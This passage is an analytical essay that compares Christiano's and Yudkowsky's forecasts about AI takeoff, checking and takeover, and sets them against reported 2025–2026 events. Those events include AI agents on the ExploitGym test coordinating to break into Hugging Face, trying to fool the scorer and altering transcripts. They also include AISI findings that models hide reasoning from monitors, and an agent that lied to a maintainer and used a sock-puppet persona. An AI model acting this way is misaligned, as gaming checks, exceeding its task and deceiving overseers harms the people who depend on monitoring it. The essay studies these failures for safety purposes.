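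A commenter on the original post had raised a similar worry. This person expected the dangerous AI to resemble the human brain, learning a model of the world and using it to plan, and thought that language models were on a different and much safer path. In that case, the important question is how long the dangerous path would have a large share of the field's attention before it produced an AI that could destroy the world. The commenter found a couple of years entirely plausible and ten years implausibly long, and thought even zero years was possible if the leading team's results looked mediocre until the team had fixed the problems.

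Another reader replied that a couple of years was consistent with Christiano's view, which is fair, since he allowed for a transition of months. Zero years would be harder to reconcile with it, because the immediate predecessors would be poor systems that hardly anyone was watching, like the "weird prototype" Yudkowsky had imagined in 2021. Christiano could still say that language models would have transformed the world in the meantime, and that the newcomer would have to contend with them. The commenter expected language models to become more impressive without changing very much. The commenter and Christiano therefore disagreed less about speed than about whether the AI people were already using was an early version of the AI they should fear.

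### Checking and persuading

In disagreement 19, Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check a powerful AI's plan "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued from practical experience of research and development that checking is "much, much easier" than inventing in almost every field. For example, an engineer who could never have invented a new alloy can still test its strength by bending a bar of it until it breaks.

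One hope associated with Christiano is to extend this to long pieces of reasoning by breaking them into steps small enough for people to judge one at a time. Each judge sees very little, which gives the AI fewer ways to trick them. Kosoy thought this worked for formal proofs and not for much else. The rules for checking a line of a proof are fixed in advance. A long informal argument relies on concepts developed along the way, which a reader who sees only one piece cannot learn.

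Christiano himself gave a more awkward qualification in a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists ten difficulties from an Alignment Research Center report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. One is that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, using facts or reasoning so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed action for a very long time. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by strong uncontainability. It could also weaken the advantage of checking over inventing, since the engineer has to trust the instrument that records when the bar broke. Another difficulty is that human-style science may be less efficient than opaque models found by gradient descent, so that AIs know things people don't, even when the AIs are trying to help.

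The footnote is consistent with the numbered points, though it is in some tension with disagreement 22. Christiano explained in disagreement 21 that his research focuses on cases where almost everything goes against us, and that most of the hopes on his list aren't central to it. His research addressed the kind of AI that Yudkowsky feared, though he thought more ordinary AI would probably come first.

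Checking also fails if the AI can manipulate the checker. Yudkowsky seemed to assume that any AI capable of a pivotal act would be very good at manipulating people, so having AIs criticise one another in front of a human judge would be pointless. In disagreement 25, Christiano replied that AIs could just as easily become good at research before they become good at manipulation. He argued that developers will train AIs mainly for research, give them tools made for it and have many of them collaborate on it, while an AI trying to win a debate often has to manipulate its judge alone. He also suspected, very weakly, that research would suit AIs better, because it is so unlike anything humans evolved to do, whereas people have always had to persuade each other and so are harder to beat at persuasion.

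This gives some reason to expect a period when AIs are excellent at research but only ordinary at persuasion. An ordinary persuader can still fool people, especially a judge who doesn't understand the subject well.

### Familiar means and a short warning

Christiano did not think any of this made people safe. He agreed that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt "coup", leaving little opportunity to resist. He expected AI to become "wildly superhuman" eventually, and saw no strong technical barrier around the human level. He also thought most intellectuals badly overestimated the time between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognisable. He thought this would probably take years and might take months.

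In agreement 7, Christiano was more specific. He thought it seemed that less than a year would separate a world in which AI only helps with research from one in which it controls everything, including killer robots everywhere. People might understand each stage of such a change as it happened and still have no time to pass a law about it.

He also agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argued in disagreement 1 that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then. He said they can build toy versions of alignment failures now and see which remedies help. But nothing forces them to. Companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so a developer can ignore the early failures and press on. Christiano thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but had a smaller effect on the scientific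 one. If he was right, people could die from a danger they had foreseen and knew how to study.

### Kosoy's verdict

One reader of the post later wrote that most people working on the problem had been closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky, and mostly still were. Kosoy was not one of them. In her December 2023 review, she said she thought the post was a reasonable guide to the disagreement but hard to follow in places, because Christiano answers Yudkowsky's points without first restating them.

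She sympathised with the charge that Yudkowsky makes confident claims on vague arguments, and cited his mistaken prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. But she leaned towards his view on takeoff, and found a fairly fast one quite plausible. She thought human brains had several important properties that the AI of the time lacked, and expected progress to come in spurts as researchers discovered how to reproduce them. That also led her to expect transformative AI later than either man did, and was one reason she was more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

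Kosoy's main criticism was that uncertainty should make people more worried, whereas Christiano often replies to Yudkowsky that nobody knows yet. She compared AI to a rocket. If engineers have overlooked something in the design, it is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel, and she thought a good future was a similarly narrow target. She wanted people to stop advancing AI and think long and hard first, since they could still learn plenty from theory and from experiments on existing algorithms.

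The rocket argument is about whether things will go well, and it doesn't support either man's account of how an early AI would act. An overlooked flaw can wreck a project even when every step looked familiar. But the argument does show that Christiano's forecast can justify little in practice, because someone could accept the whole forecast and still agree with Kosoy that developers should stop.

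Kosoy had divided the field into people who hope to learn from experiments on real systems and people who would rather solve the problems on paper first, and she put Yudkowsky in the second group. He objected that he didn't expect paper solutions to work either. He wrote that guessing the answer was impossibly hard, even with some safe tries on weaker systems, and that humanity should "back off and augment intelligence before proceeding".

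## 2025 and 2026: what AI agents did, and what each man says now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They separated easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Likewise, they said they knew that people would lose to a superintelligence, but not when or how.

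The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares offered it as one way things could go and expected real events to differ. For much of the story, Sable uses recognisable methods, such as copying itself to other computers, making money and manipulating people. Stranger technology appears near the end. Sable's methods may be recognisable only because humans wrote the story and could only include plans that humans can think of.

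Christiano's objection is about the AIs that come before a superintelligence, and the Lawfare reviewer thought the book had left questions about that period unsettled. By the end of 2026, people had a good deal of evidence about that period.

### AI research speeds up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives people and models the same tasks and times the people. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

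This looks like what Christiano expected in 2021, when he guessed that coding assistants would start out poor and improve a little at a time. Models did not jump from doing an hour's work to doing a year's. But at this rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a model that can do a day's work is followed a year later by one that can do two working weeks' worth. Gradual progress can still leave people only a few months with an AI of roughly their own ability. *The Problem* points out that within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one to the strongest.

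AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the summary of METR's findings in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for more than half of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

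Anthropic may be near the point Christiano described in 2021, at which people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people alone. This is an inference that METR doesn't make. The comparison is also rough, because METR's baseline was 2024, when programmers already had help from AI.

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can examine this directly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Christiano seems to have been right that there would be an intermediate stage, but most people are learning about it second-hand.

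AI may not speed up everything equally, either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kosoy had suggested in 2023 that AI might accelerate AI research more than alignment research. Two tests are slim evidence for that, but Christiano's hopes depended partly on AI accelerating both.

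### A proof that experts had not foreseen

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can, which means that computer scientists expect no fast method for doing so. Aaronson reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

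Aaronson reported that OpenAI had also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. He was writing about mathematics, not about Christiano and Yudkowsky, but the proof illustrates something they had argued about. The AI made a move that specialists hadn't thought of, so within this small domain it was uncontainable in Yudkowsky's sense. It was not strongly uncontainable, because people could recognise the answer once they had it. That supports Christiano's view that checking is easier than inventing, but this is the kind of case most favourable to him, because no program like Lean exists for checking plans that involve governments, laboratories and other people.

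### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It intended the agents to work separately. The test's designers thought perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents stuck with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. In under a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

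Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Much of the agents' behaviour resembled that of people in a large office. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances on the test, and pressured those who hesitated. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, the group began signing important messages.

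The agents' reasoning was also easy to follow. They often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their assignment, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on. One agent refused to join. Another asked the group whether it should email a real researcher from an account it had broken into, and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as social engineering. But more than 90 per cent of the agents active at the height of the attack took part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and found none that actually alerted one.

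Some of this resembles what Christiano wrote in 2022, though Wijk and colleagues don't make the comparison. He expected early AIs to combine modest skills in large collaborative projects, and the investigators thought these agents had achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. But he had described AIs working on projects alongside people, whereas these agents collaborated on a project that no person wanted.

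People still misjudged what the agents wanted. Press reports said they had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, and Cotra had assumed before the investigation that they wanted to steal the answers. But the agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They thought it would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats. They were wrong, and could have handed in their answers and received full marks, so nobody would have predicted the attack by asking what a perfectly rational cheat would do. Yudkowsky had observed in 2015 that an agent needn't be smarter than people to surprise them, and one way to do that is to make a mistake they wouldn't expect.

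Cotra had also pictured a few agents escaping separately. She hadn't expected agents to organise on this scale, sacrifice their own chances for the group, or go to such lengths to tamper with the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained altered passages, although the ones the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

OpenAI took surprisingly long to notice what its agents were doing. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. In early July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI investigated, erased the messages and then restarted its experiments on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI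 discovered that its own agents were responsible.

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide most of its actions would behave well until it could get away with everything. These agents misbehaved without waiting for that point. They took account of the scorer and automated security checks but rarely considered hiding from people, who discovered what they had done. Christiano had expected this kind of warning, a serious failure well short of catastrophe. By late August OpenAI had slowed its development of new models and more than 100 companies had signed a letter about AI-powered attacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Cotra was less reassured. She thought the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people, and she wasn't sure anyone would get another warning this clear before it was too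 late.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the incident "exactly what has been predicted". He added that if somebody had posted it as a story on the forum LessWrong, readers would have dismissed it as too on the nose. So people had foreseen this sort of behaviour, but the company running the test wasn't watching for it closely enough.

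Even afterwards, nobody could read all the evidence. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. People could understand almost any message they picked out, but there were far too many to go through. This differs from chess, where a novice can't follow a strong engine because its moves are too clever.

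### Models that write down less

The investigators could follow the agents' thinking only because the agents wrote it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracks how long people can rely on this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines a model as monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving. The monitor is often another AI, which reads the model's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

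In one test, AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

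AISI's results bear on Christiano's suggestion that AIs might learn most of their science through explicit reasoning, though its researchers weren't writing about the 2022 lists. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning might still reason that way, but nobody could confirm it by reading the model's output. For now this affects short problems more than long projects. On a task that would take a person several days, a model will probably have to write a lot down, and it will have to run code or send messages that other people can see.

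People may not worry enough about what they see. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano described an AISI test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Field (2026) recounts in *‘Sock puppets’* that the agent encountered a human maintainer, lied to hide what it had done, and created a second persona that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. This trick is common in online arguments, but it can still fool someone who doesn't suspect it.

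### Christiano's forecasts

In 2022 Christiano put the chance of a singularity, an explosive transformation driven by AI, at about 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. The page for his 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives the same figures and describes his timelines as "relatively modest". The 15 per cent comes to about 2 per cent a year if spread evenly over the years to 2030.

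His new figures are very different. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. Dividing the second figure by the first doesn't give the chance that a superintelligence would take over, because only the takeover figure allows for developers slowing down. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano told his Toronto audience a takeover was "something like a coin flip" over the next three years if developers go at full speed.

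Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano cited METR's study of Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

He uses "takeover" to mean that AIs pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The route he fears begins with companies automating more and more of AI development. This gives them more and better labour for building the next AI, which speeds up development further, until they can no longer control what they are producing. They may not notice in time, or they may notice but be afraid to slow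 down because a rival could steal their models or methods and carry on.

The early steps are familiar. AIs write code and run experiments, managers trust them with more, and spies steal secrets. By the end, the AIs are much better than people at almost everything, and Christiano has always accepted that people might not be able to follow what such a system does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought this world was remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing.

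Christiano has changed the setting of his scenario as well as its timing. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he imagined people delegating the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees until nobody could reverse it. Everyone would have lived through that change. The danger he described in 2026 could develop largely inside AI companies. Patel summarised him as saying that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely in a data centre.

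World output is growing far too slowly for a slow takeoff as Christiano defined it in "Takeoff Speeds". If superintelligence arrives by late 2027 and growth then explodes, the takeoff will have been fast by that definition, and the economy will have looked fairly ordinary until late, as Yudkowsky said it would. This is an inference from Christiano's old definition, and he has not conceded it. The outcome would be awkward for "Takeoff Speeds", though Christiano always gave it a substantial chance. Researchers inside the companies would still have watched AI improve step by step.

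His recommendations have become more drastic too. He thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he said would take at least months and possibly a year. He doesn't believe any single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

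### Yudkowsky and Soares a year after the book

On the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year in a post with the same title. They wrote that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos, and that in April it had announced a project to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

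Either side could use that example. A company that discovers an ability like this by accident doesn't know what its next model will be able to do, and Yudkowsky has long warned that greater intelligence opens up options nobody planned for. But Anthropic noticed the ability while it still had time to warn others, and Christiano's argument depends on developers being able to do that.

Yudkowsky and colleagues, writing about the Hugging Face attack, emphasized how long people didn't know what was happening. They dated the first escapes inside OpenAI to May, and complained that the company disclosed only part of what had happened at the end of July and that the public didn't learn how bad things were until August. They described agents that debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves. These agents sound more like human conspirators than the utterly alien minds of *AGI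 Ruin*. But Yudkowsky's claim was about much more powerful AIs, and a model trained on human writing may sound human whatever is going on inside it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both now want AI developers to hold back. *The Problem*, written by Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI, called for an aggressive policy response to avert catastrophe. Christiano proposed a pause until developers had fixed their security. After that, he would still rely on AIs to help solve alignment, and Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people would be unable to check the AIs' solution.
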